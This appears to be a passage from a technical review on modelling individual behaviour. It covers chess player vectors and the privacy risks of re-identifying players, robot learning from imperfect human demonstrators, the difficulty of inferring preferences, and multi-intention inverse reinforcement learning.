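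The engine's evaluations mattered far more for the strongest players. For players rated above 3000, the model with evaluations reduced the cross-entropy by 22% compared with Maia-3, and the personal vector lowered it by about another 1%. Many of these players' choices had been hard to predict because the player had calculated the consequences of the move Maia-3 rated most likely, and Maia-3 had not. A fuller description of the situation helped here because the apparent human variation was partly due to this gap in the model.

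Carlson also measured how closely the vectors track strength. For club players, a simple regression on the vector explained 12% of the variation in ratings. When he instead started new players at the average vector for their rating band, the figure rose to 48%, so this method mixes skill back into the vector. But it helped immediately, whereas a vector started from zero needed about 60 moves, or two games, to do better than no personal vector.

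### Is accuracy a good measure of style?

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* reports an even smaller gain. Vectors for 16 champions, each initialized from Maia-2's vector for ratings above 2000, raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Alekhine gained 1.4 points, while Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen lost a little. The average gain is about what Tang and colleagues found without enrichment, a stage this study also skipped. The weak result may therefore be due more to the frozen network than to similarity between the champions' styles.

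The researchers conclude instead that accuracy is a poor measure of style, because people vary their play. Suppose someone opens with the king's pawn 60% of the time and the queen's pawn 40% of the time. A model that always predicts the king's pawn is right 60% of the time. A model that plays each move as often as the person does imitates them better, but it matches only 52% of their choices (0.6² + 0.4²).

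One proposed alternative compares players by their overall mix of moves. The method compresses the board before and after each move into a point on a map, divides the map into 225 cells and counts how many moves land in each. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart two of these distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Two samples of the same champion's games differed by at most 0.069, and samples from different champions differed by at least 0.101.

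On this measure, the champions' vectors reduced the average divergence from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a search that looks ahead before choosing a move reduced it further, to 0.101, but accuracy fell sharply to 26.3%. The researchers take the lower divergence as a sign that search brings the model's style closer to the champion's, but they warn that search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the map.

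The measure also compares only totals, so a model can score well by playing the right kinds of moves in the wrong positions. And the distance of 0.101 is no smaller than the distance between the two most similar champions, even though the model chose its moves in positions from games by the champion it was meant to imitate.

Cross-entropy deals with the original objection more simply, because on average it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the person's real frequencies. The 60–40 model therefore scores better than the one that is certain of the king's pawn. Cross-entropy can also reflect a change in preference among good moves that leaves the top prediction the same, as in Carlson's results. But it still scores each move separately, and a person's style may show only over a whole game.

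*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tests player models on whole games. Hanna modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against opponents outside the group. He then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. He trained the base network from scratch without any of the eight players' games, so it could not have memorised the games used for testing.

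Hanna tried two kinds of personal model. The first gives each player a vector of 128 numbers, initialised from the network's vector for their rating. The second keeps the rating vector unchanged and adjusts the scores of the five most likely moves according to how well each fits a 32-number vector for the player. On held-out games, the first raised the typical probability of the move played by about 0.7% relative to the rating-only model, for example from 40% to 40.3%. The second raised it by about 0.9%, but this was measured on a shortlist of moves, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Yet for all eight players and both methods, the player's own vector predicted their moves better than any of the other seven players' vectors did.

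The simulated games differed more clearly. Hanna measured how much of the probability would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the real one.

| Distance from the real games | Rating only | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, draws and losses, 128-number vector | 0.164 | 0.150 |
| Wins, draws and losses, adjusted candidates | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Openings, 128-number vector | 0.554 | 0.537 |
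| Openings, adjusted candidates | 0.555 | 0.437 |

The two models, trained on the same people's games, captured different things about them. The vector that started from a rating mostly improved the results of games, while the adjustment to candidate moves improved the openings. A plausible reason is that the vector works through the input the network uses to represent strength.

The improvement in openings depends on matching each player with their own model. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight personal models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. The size of the improvement is less certain, because each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games. With so few games, even a perfect model would have a distance of over 0.3. This unavoidable distance was about 0.06 lower for the personal models, which could account for roughly half of the improvement.

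### When a vector identifies its owner

Person vectors thus improve predictions only slightly but identify people very well. Given about 20 games, Maia4All's matching network can pick out the player from 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy. Maia4All learns from so little data partly by matching newcomers to players they resemble. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* reports 94% accuracy in identifying a player among 47,864 from 100 games.

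A vector that predicts someone's choices better than other people's vectors do can also be used to recognise that person. It is therefore personal data in the ordinary sense, even if it has no name attached. Deleting usernames offers limited protection, because anyone with another sample of the same person's games can compute a second vector and compare the two.

Many players keep a second account to try out ideas in private. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss the risk that the encoder could link this account to a player's main one. People with little power often benefit most from anonymity. The encoder's vectors might also reveal traits such as gender or nationality, though the researchers did not test this. A player can make identification harder by using different openings on each account, but this takes effort and means playing less naturally.

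A vector that can generate a player's moves raises a further problem, because other people can practise against it. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Mimetic Models*, consider someone preparing for a tournament with a model of their opponent. That person could take back moves, try positions the opponent has never faced, or have a strong engine search for weaknesses. Chess players have always studied each other's games, but the model generalises from those games for them, perhaps better than a person could. In 2022 it was still an open question whether this works better than ordinary preparation. If it does, players without such models would be at a disadvantage. The person being imitated may also never have agreed to it.

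Carlson's training method offers one way to let people opt out. During training, he replaces a player's vector with a generic one 10% of the time so that the system also works for players it wasn't trained on. Someone who doesn't want a personal vector could use the generic one permanently. For strong players, this would reduce accuracy very little, so the case for storing their vectors without asking is weak. Accuracy would fall more in a system like Maia4All, where the vector adds almost two percentage points.

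McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose chess partly because linking people to their games does relatively little harm. But their encoder needs only a record of decisions grouped by person, and they name driving and mobile-phone location data as more worrying cases.

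## Robot teachers: telling mistakes apart from preferences

A robot should not learn its teacher's mistakes, whereas a chess model built to predict a player's moves should predict the habitual blunders too. Two methods use person vectors to describe how each demonstrator errs, so that training can remove or discount the errors. MIND MELD learns how a person errs from practice tasks with known answers. Without known answers, ILEED estimates each person's skill from how closely they follow a policy that it learns from all the demonstrators together.

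### Correcting a teacher's steering

A robot trained only on good driving has no examples of how to recover once it drifts off course, so its mistakes can compound. DAgger, a widely used method from 2011, lets the robot act while a person supplies the action it should have taken at each moment. The robot adds these corrections to its data, retrains and tries again. This works well when the corrections are good, but people find it hard to give good ones. In a driving simulator, for example, they turn a wheel that has no effect on the car, so they get no feedback when they turn too far or too late.

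In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues try to improve people's corrections before the robot learns from them. They assume that each person makes similar errors from task to task, so everyone starts with calibration tasks, watching the same recorded drives and steering as they think the car should have steered. The researchers know where the car was supposed to go, so they can use path-planning software to compute the right wheel angle at every moment. A network then learns to predict the difference, o − a, between the computed angle o and the person's angle a.

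The first part of the network is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence forwards and backwards. It summarises the person's wheel movements shortly before and after a given moment. A second part combines this summary with the person's vector and predicts the difference, which the system adds to the person's angle.

Suppose a teacher reacts half a second late and turns the wheel 1.5 times as far as necessary. Then

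a(t) = 1.5 × o(t − 0.5), so o(t) = a(t + 0.5) / 1.5.

If a driver steers half a second late and too sharply, a wheel angle of 30 degrees after 10.5 seconds could mean that the right angle after 10 seconds was 20 degrees. The network processes the sequence in both directions because working out the right angle at a given moment requires the movement that came later. It also needs the driver's vector, because the same movements from someone who steers early and too gently would need the opposite correction.

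Schrum and colleagues learn the vector by variational inference, with the same kind of mutual-information term as in the Personalized Neural Tree. A third part of their network estimates a probability distribution over the vector from the summary and the predicted difference. They fit a new teacher's vector to that teacher's calibration tasks in the same way as the Personalized Neural Tree.

The network receives the teacher's wheel movements but no view of the road. It can shift or rescale those movements, but the information about where to go still has to come from the teacher.

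### Forty-two people teach three cars

*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reports a 63% improvement in corrections in a pilot study with 34 people, measured on a calibration task kept out of training. For the main study, Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people, then asked 42 others to teach a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. Each person taught three cars in random order: one learned by behaviour cloning, one by DAgger from the person's raw corrections, and one from corrections improved by MIND MELD.

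On the calibration tasks, the network improved the corrections of the 42 newcomers by 37.6%, compared with 55% for the people it had trained on. The cars that learned from improved corrections reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained by behaviour cloning. After seven rounds of teaching, every one of these cars had reached the ball at least once, but some cars in each of the other two groups never did. Participants also trusted these cars more than the DAgger cars and found them less work to teach, although the teacher's task was the same.

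The vectors correlated with how late or early people steered (r = 0.49) and with how far they over- or under-corrected (r = −0.47). Each tendency accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in the vectors. The vectors correlated more weakly with video-game experience (r = 0.19). MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was larger for people who steered later (r = 0.36), which would make sense if much of the benefit comes from undoing delays.

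The study does not show how much the person vector contributed, because none of the three cars learned from a network that applied the same adjustment to everyone. Such a network would also help if most people steer late. The two baselines also did not use the calibration tasks, so part of MIND MELD's advantage may come from having more information.

### Estimating skill from agreement

Many tasks have no software that can compute the right answer. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do without one. Their method, ILEED, learns a single policy π* from everybody, along with an estimate of how closely each person follows it. The expertise of person i in situation s is

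ρ = σ(f(s) · ω_i),

where σ is the logistic function, f(s) is a list of numbers for the skills that the situation requires, and ω_i is the person's vector of skills. Suppose the two skills are washing dishes and vacuuming, and someone has the vector (3, −1). When there are dishes to wash, f(s) is (1, 0) and the person's expertise is 0.95. When there is a floor to vacuum, f(s) is (0, 1) and it is 0.27.

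Expertise determines how the person's actions relate to the policy:

P(action) = ρ × π*(action) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions).

An expert with ρ = 1 follows the policy exactly, while someone with ρ = 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions such as arm movements, a less expert person's actions vary more widely around the policy's.

Training adjusts the policy, the situation features and the person vectors together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It uses only the situations, the actions and a label for who acted, so it needs no reward signal. Skilled people tend to choose the same actions, while random errors vary, so agreement among demonstrators serves as evidence of skill in place of a reward.

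The method gives more weight to demonstrations from people with more expertise. Suppose there are four possible actions and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 70%. If someone with an expertise of 0.9 takes that action, the probability that it came from the policy rather than from chance is 0.63/0.655, or 96%. For someone with an expertise of 0.2, it is 0.14/0.34, or 41%. The same action therefore counts more than twice as much when the person with the higher expertise takes it.

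The researchers don't have to know who the best demonstrators are, but they have to assume that all the demonstrators approach the same policy and that their errors are random. If all the demonstrators make the same mistake, the method learns it as correct. The mathematical analysis also assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of encountering every situation.

Even when these assumptions hold, the data may fit more than one explanation. Suppose there are two actions and everyone chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The best policy may be that mixture, with everyone an expert. It may also be to choose A every time, with everyone at an expertise of 0.4, meaning they follow the best policy 40% of the time and pick at random otherwise (0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7). Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can rule out such alternatives if situations share skills in the right way,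 because lowering people's expertise in one situation would then worsen the fit in others. The proof assumes the situation features are already correct.

In a simulated maze with obstacles, one demonstrator was nearly perfect and nine acted almost at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 from their demonstrations, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. The gains with real people were smaller. Six people of varying skill operated a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven combinations of these operators, compared with 61.6% for behaviour cloning with a memory. Both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time with all six operators together, where skill varied most, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from telling good operators from bad ones.

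ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the right order from their endgame moves, without the rules or the results of the games. The estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933, and the top two groups were almost level. In all these tests, ILEED assigned each person a single level of expertise for every situation, because letting the level vary did not improve the results. Letting it vary helped only in a simulation in which each of three demonstrators had mastered a different maze.

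The method is less suitable where people want different things. Suppose three out of four drivers always overtake on the left and the fourth always overtakes on the right. The best fit is a policy of overtaking on the left that gives the fourth driver an expertise of zero in that situation. The model then treats this driver's choices as random, although they are as consistent as everyone else's.

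*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, a follow-up by Beliaev and Pedarsani, does allow for consistent departures by letting each demonstrator's reward function differ from the common one. But it treats the difference as a bias, so a driver who prefers passing on the right still counts as mistaken.

### Errors that belong to the equipment

Even a clear error may come from the equipment rather than the person. Suppose a steering wheel reports 1.2 times the true angle, and its owner turns it 1.25 times as far as they should. The recorded angles are then 1.5 times what they should be, and nothing in this person's data shows how much of the error comes from the wheel. A person vector can absorb anything that stays constant in someone's data and helps to predict it.

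Schrum and colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone use the same simulator and wheel and watch the same drives. Outside a laboratory, a teacher working over a slow video connection would seem to have slow reactions. The adjustment would be right as long as the connection stayed the same, but it would make the corrections worse once the teacher moved to a faster one. A teacher at a site with worn-out robots, or one who always got the hardest jobs, would look clumsy.

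Better situation features can separate these causes only if several people use the same wheel or do the same job, and each person tries more than one wheel or job. The modeller could then give each wheel or site its own vector and use the person vector to account for the remaining differences.

In the pilot study, the vectors, which were meant to describe steering errors, also differed between men and women (p = 0.0015), although the network never received anyone's gender. Schrum and colleagues do not interpret this result, and only about ten of the participants were women. The difference could reflect experience with games, familiarity with the equipment or something else the researchers did not measure.

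### The scenic route

A robot that corrects its teacher needs information about what the teacher was trying to do. In the pilot paper, Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that MIND MELD assumes a single best solution, even though one driver may prefer the scenic route and another the fastest. If a driver takes the coast road every day although the motorway is quicker, there are at least three possible explanations.

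| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What a helpful car would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Correctly picks the prettier road | Take the coast road |
| Speed | Wrongly believes the coast road is faster | Take the motorway |
| Neither | Follows a habit | Take either road |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

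More observation does not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Even the opposite of the true reward function can fit the person's behaviour. If a planner p turns a reward function R into some behaviour, a planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p turns −R into the same behaviour. In the example, the driver could hate scenery and always do what they hate.

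Opposite rewards can explain the same action even without such a perverse planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this round, and each leads her to call.

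Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. The explanation that someone wants nothing and just behaves as they do needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to specify every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

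This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If the behaviour comes from wants and biases, a sensible explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. The explanation without wants would then have to include the sensible one to describe the behaviour compactly, which would make it slightly longer. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where a "law" that lists everything that happens is always available.

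The reversed reward is harder to dismiss because it adds little more than a pair of minus signs. The explanation that the driver loves scenery is only slightly simpler than the explanation that the driver hates it, yet a car that acted on one would do the opposite of a car that acted on the other. Asking the driver helps only if we assume the answer is sincere and the driver understands their own motives, because an answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

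### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much different assumptions help. They simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence moving around small grid worlds. They inferred each demonstrator's reward function and measured how much true reward a planner could earn by pursuing the inferred function. The table shows the average reward earned as a percentage of the maximum.

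| Assumption about the demonstrator | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Rewards are known in some of the tasks | 89.5 |
| Planning starts out as rational, then adapts to the data | 86.4 |
| Noisily rational, as in the Bradley–Terry model | 79.7 |
| Perfectly rational | 67.0 |
| No starting assumption about planning | 2.6 |

The method without a starting assumption recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrators wanted, but it predicted their actions best. For rational demonstrators, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new grid worlds, compared with 63.6% for the version that started by assuming rationality. High held-out accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has separated someone's wants from their mistakes, and this also applies to models that use person vectors.

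These were simulations, and all the methods in the table used an approximate planner. With an exact planner, the reward earned for rational demonstrators rose from about 87% to 98%, so a better planner may matter as much as better assumptions about bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which wrong assumptions about behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward. Those errors shrank as the assumptions improved, so an approximately correct model of someone's biases can still be useful.

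A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away however much the rewards are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which one they value more.

A system can also use information about someone's beliefs and other wants to tell mistakes from preferences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If he is already known to hate anchovies, a mistake is more likely. People usually interpret one another this way, but a system that inferred Ben's dislike from his earlier behaviour would have needed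 similar assumptions about which of those earlier actions were mistakes.

### An answer key for values

In MIND MELD's calibration tasks, the researchers set the goal, so they know what the teacher is trying to achieve and can attribute departures from the computed answer to error. The method still assumes that people err in the same way on other tasks. Even in the calibration tasks, the computed answer depends on a judgement about what good driving is. Someone who swings wide around an obstacle may want a larger safety margin, but the network would learn to reduce that margin.

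Nobody can compute such a key for what a person ought to want. Researchers could ask people to compare two answers to a factual question, one of them false, to measure how knowledgeable or careful each person is. That would help them discount careless judgements, but it would not help with someone who consistently prefers blunt answers to gentle ones, because neither preference is incorrect. If the researchers wrote a key anyway, the "corrected" preferences would partly be the researchers' own. Using the majority's choices as the key would repeat ILEED's treatment of the driver who overtakes on the right.

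Using a person's own better-informed judgement as the standard is an ethical choice, even if it may seem fairer. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that smoking is almost harmless. Medical evidence can show that the belief is false, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should help this person to smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the risks.

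## Inferring a shared goal and individual strategies from demonstrations

Methods that infer rewards usually ignore errors by assuming that all demonstrators are good at getting what they want. But people who demonstrate the same task often want partly different things. For example, one driver may take the coast road and another the motorway, and both may be driving well by their own standards.

### What a single reward gets wrong

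Most of these methods build on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that the probability of a trajectory, such as one complete trip, is proportional to e^(total reward), so a trip worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The method looks for the reward function that makes the recorded trips most probable. The resulting distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the recorded behaviour on average, so it adds the fewest assumptions. With only two trips to choose from, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

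Suppose two drivers both avoid collisions, but only one also values speed. They often choose between two equally safe roads, one of which is a minute faster. The driver who doesn't care about speed takes each road half the time, so a saved minute is worth 0 points to this driver. The other takes the faster road 95% of the time, so a saved minute is worth about 3 points, or ln(0.95/0.05). If both make the same number of trips, 72.5% of their combined trips are on the faster road. A single reward function fitted to the combined trips assigns about 1 point to a saved minute, which is wrong for both drivers.

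The error matters when speed and safety conflict. Suppose a shortcut saves a minute but carries a small risk of collision, which both drivers count as a loss of 0.5 points. A car that maximises the single reward takes the shortcut, although one driver gains nothing from the risk. If both drivers instead count the risk as a loss of 2 points, the car avoids the shortcut, although the other driver would take it. Pooling still helps to estimate how bad a collision is, because the drivers agree on that.

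### A shared reward with a strategy added

In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) pool only what demonstrators have in common. Their method, MSRD, gives each strategy i the reward

R_i = R₀ + α_i S_i,

where R₀ is a task reward shared by everyone, S_i is a reward specific to the strategy, and α_i is a weight that the researchers set. In the example, R₀ could contain the cost of collisions, and S_i the value that one driver places on speed. Eldagla and colleagues split a reward model for chatbot answers in a similar way, but with a short list of weights for each person. In MSRD, each S_i is a whole neural network.

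The formula does not determine how to divide the reward between R₀ and S_i, since R₀ could be zero and each S_i could contain everything. Chen and colleagues assume that demonstrators care more about completing the task than about following their strategy, so S_i should be small. They first considered ordinary network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Each strategy would have its own complete reward network, and R₀ would learn what these networks had in common while training also kept them close to R₀. This would hinder their learning until R₀ had learned something useful. In the final design, R₀ learns directly from all the demonstrations, each S_i learns only what must be added to R₀, and training penalises the average size of S_i.

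MSRD learns rewards and policies together, using a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It repeats four steps for each strategy:

1. The current policy for the strategy generates some trajectories.
2. The system draws the same number of demonstrations of that strategy.
3. It adjusts R₀ and S_i so that a classifier based on R_i gets better at telling demonstrated actions from generated ones, while the penalty keeps S_i small.
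4. It scores the generated trajectories with R_i and updates the policy to earn higher scores.

The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstrator as e^R / (e^R + π), where π is the probability that the policy would take that action.

### Pendulums, a hopping robot and table tennis

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD in two simulations where they knew the true rewards. In one, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, using 20 strategies such as letting the pole lean slightly to one side. In the other, a one-legged robot moves forward by hopping or crawling. The table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. AIRL learned the shared task reward from the pooled demonstrations and the strategy rewards from each strategy separately.

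| Reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Shared task, pole | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Shared task, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy, pole (average of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The shared reward for the pole was highest when the pole was nearly upright, while the individual strategy rewards favoured leaning left or right. However, the demonstrations came from policies trained on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from the other policies, so the true rewards had the same additive form that MSRD assumes. A person's preferences may not be additive, for example if they care about speed only once they are sure of being safe.

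In the table-tennis experiment, ten graduate students guided a robot arm through three strokes (push, slice and topspin), both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The shared reward averaged 1.48 for the original demonstrations and 1.28 for versions the researchers had altered so that the ball was not returned.

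Every participant performed every stroke, and MSRD received labels for the strokes rather than the people. This means the "personal" part represents a stroke, and the experiment does not show that MSRD can separate one person's preferences from another's. The same formula would work with a label for each person.

### Adding people later

MSRD needs all the demonstrations and their labels at the start. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) describes FLAIR, which removes both requirements. When a new demonstration arrives, FLAIR first tries to reproduce it with a mixture of the strategies it already has. The mixture's action is a weighted average of those strategies' actions, such as 90% topspin and 10% lob. FLAIR tries random sets of weights, runs each mixture and compares the situations the mixture passes through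 with those in the demonstration. If no mixture comes close enough, FLAIR trains a new strategy with AIRL and keeps it only if it fits the demonstration better than the best mixture does.

The weights are in effect a person vector, and each weight is interpretable. However, an equal mixture of overtaking on the left and overtaking on the right would drive into the car ahead. FLAIR would reject that mixture because the resulting trajectory would be very different from the demonstration, but only after running it.

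FLAIR also ties the weights to the strategy rewards. If a demonstration has a 25% weight on topspin, the topspin reward should make it a quarter as probable as the pure topspin example, so its total reward should be about 1.4 points lower. Without this rule, the average return on the pole task fell from −38.5 to −129.6.

In three simulated tasks, FLAIR's policies earned 57% more reward on average than the best alternative's, and fitting a mixture took 78% fewer practice runs than training a new policy. In a larger test, the researchers generated 100 demonstrations from five policies and random mixtures of them. FLAIR learned 17, 10 and 6 strategies in the three tasks, although five should have been enough.

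In the same experiments, MSRD's policies did worse in two of the three tasks than policies that AIRL had trained separately on each demonstration. But MSRD's shared reward was closer to the true task reward than the one AIRL learned from pooled data. In a walking task, the correlation with the true reward was 0.40 for MSRD, 0.28 for AIRL and 0.58 for FLAIR. Separating out the shared reward therefore helped to identify the common goal, even where it did not help to imitate individuals.

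The best evidence from real people comes from a second table-tennis study. One person demonstrated four strokes, and the researchers used them to train four policies and make 20 mixtures. Another 28 people then each demonstrated their preferred stroke. They later returned to watch the robot and, without knowing which policy it was using, rated how well it did the task and how well it matched their style.

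| Policy | Task (16 to 80) | Style (24 to 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Policy learned from that person alone | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Worst-matching mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The large difference in style between the best and worst mixtures suggests that people recognised something of their own stroke. The best mixtures' advantage over a policy learned from one person is smaller and may partly reflect smoother movement, since several participants called the single-person policies jerky. The study also provides little evidence about inferring rewards, because the researchers trained the four stroke policies by imitation.

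### Sorting demonstrations by intention

A different approach is to assume a few distinct intentions, each with its own reward, and infer which one produced each demonstration. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, give the example of taxi drivers who take different routes between the same two places because some passengers want the cheapest trip and others the fastest. Here the intention depends on the trip, so the same driver may take the cheapest route on one trip and the fastest on another.

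If the number of intentions is known, the usual method is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates how likely it is that each trip came from each intention. Suppose 60% of trips aim to save money and 40% to save time, and a certain route has a probability of 2% under the first aim and 9% under the second. The probability that this trip aimed to save time is then

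0.4 × 0.09 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.09) = 75%.

The second step re-estimates each intention's share and refits its reward, counting this trip as three-quarters of a time-saving trip and one-quarter of a money-saving one.

This procedure can converge to a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. To avoid this, Snoswell and colleagues first cluster trips with similar features, such as length and duration. They prove that if typical trips with the same intention are close together and far from trips with other intentions, this start is nearly optimal, in the sense that the next round of expectation-maximisation would barely change the assignments. This does not guarantee that the intentions are the true ones.

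Often nobody knows how many intentions there are. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), lets the number grow by using the Chinese restaurant process. The model first gives each trip a prior probability of joining each existing intention, in proportion to the number of other trips already there, and a small probability of starting a new one, which is set by the parameter α. If nine other trips are split six to three and α is 1, these probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The model then multiplies each probability by how well that intention explains the trip.

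In simulated grid worlds with one to six true intentions, this method was less sensitive to the true number of intentions than versions that always assumed two or five. Researchers must still choose α, and higher values produce more intentions. The intention-specific rewards all use features from a shared network, but those features do not necessarily represent a common goal.

In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) reverse the order by clustering trajectories before learning rewards. An encoder turns each trajectory into a vector, placing similar movements close together. An algorithm then finds clusters without being told how many there are, and the system learns a reward for each one. On a simulated hopping robot with three behaviours, the clusters matched the true groups perfectly. A successor to InfoGAIL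 also scored 1.00 for agreement with the true groups when it had three codes, but 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve.

In another test, a robot arm reached for one of six targets, and the method found twelve clusters instead of six, one for each direction the elbow could bend at each target. Mone and colleagues relate this to the division between task and strategy in MSRD. The true reward did not depend on the elbow's position, but each learned reward penalised the position used in the other cluster for the same target. When they scored each movement by the higher of the two learned rewards for its target, the distance from the true reward fell from 0.71 to 0.54, where 0 means equivalent.

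Clustering by behaviour therefore separates people who pursue the same goal in different ways. It would also group together people who behave alike for different reasons, such as poker players who call a bet to win money and those who call to flatter an opponent. All the demonstrators in these tests were simulated, and the researchers leave comparison with people's stated intentions to future work.

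### Types or a continuous vector

Types are enough when behaviour falls into well-separated groups and people within a group differ little. Types are also easier to inspect than a continuous vector, and a system can offer them as a menu. A vector is better for differences of degree, such as how much each person values a saved minute.

Suppose a model has two types of driver, who value a minute at 0 and 3 points, and a new driver values it at 1.5. This driver takes the faster of two equally safe roads about 82% of the time. The model can assign a 50% probability to each type, but this only represents uncertainty about which type the driver is, and it gives the faster road a probability of 72.5%. After 100 typical trips, the model assigns nearly all its probability to the 3-point type and gives the faster road a probability of 95%, so more data don't correct the error. Adding more types reduces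 the error but leaves less data for each type. FLAIR's mixtures avoid this problem by letting a person be partly one type and partly another.

Neither a fixed type nor a fixed vector works well if someone's aims change. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, modelled ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth with water at one point. A model that switched between separate intentions predicted their movements better than one whose reward changed smoothly. Two intentions, which the researchers called "thirsty" and "tired", gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. The mice usually headed for the water first and later returned to the entrance. A single vector for each mouse would have averaged the two intentions. In a simulation, however, the switching model predicted better even when both models had only one intention,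 so part of its advantage may come from how it infers rewards.

### What several experts can reveal

Even a perfect record of one person's behaviour leaves many possible rewards. This is true even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not assume. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) write the possible rewards for a maximum-entropy planner as

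r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π is the person's policy, T is the probability that action a leads from situation s to s′, λ sets how much the person varies their actions, and γ is the value now of one point received a step later. The function v can be anything, so there is one free number for every situation. Setting v = 0 and λ = 1 gives Rawat and Rust's extreme case, in which the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability.

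Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour because rewards can be moved through time. Suppose a reward function gives a driver an extra 5 points for joining a motorway and takes away 5.56 points one step later. For a driver with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later loss is worth 5 points now, so it cancels the gain and the driver behaves the same way. A driver with γ = 0.5 would count the loss as only 2.78 points and join the motorway more often. If both drivers have the same reward function and neither joins motorways unusually often, an observer can rule out the extra points.

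The same reasoning applies when two experts act in environments where actions have different consequences. Building on work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Rolland and colleagues give an exact test. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is determined up to an added constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of situations. In a grid of 100 squares, making one expert's moves go astray more often than the other's was enough to meet this condition.

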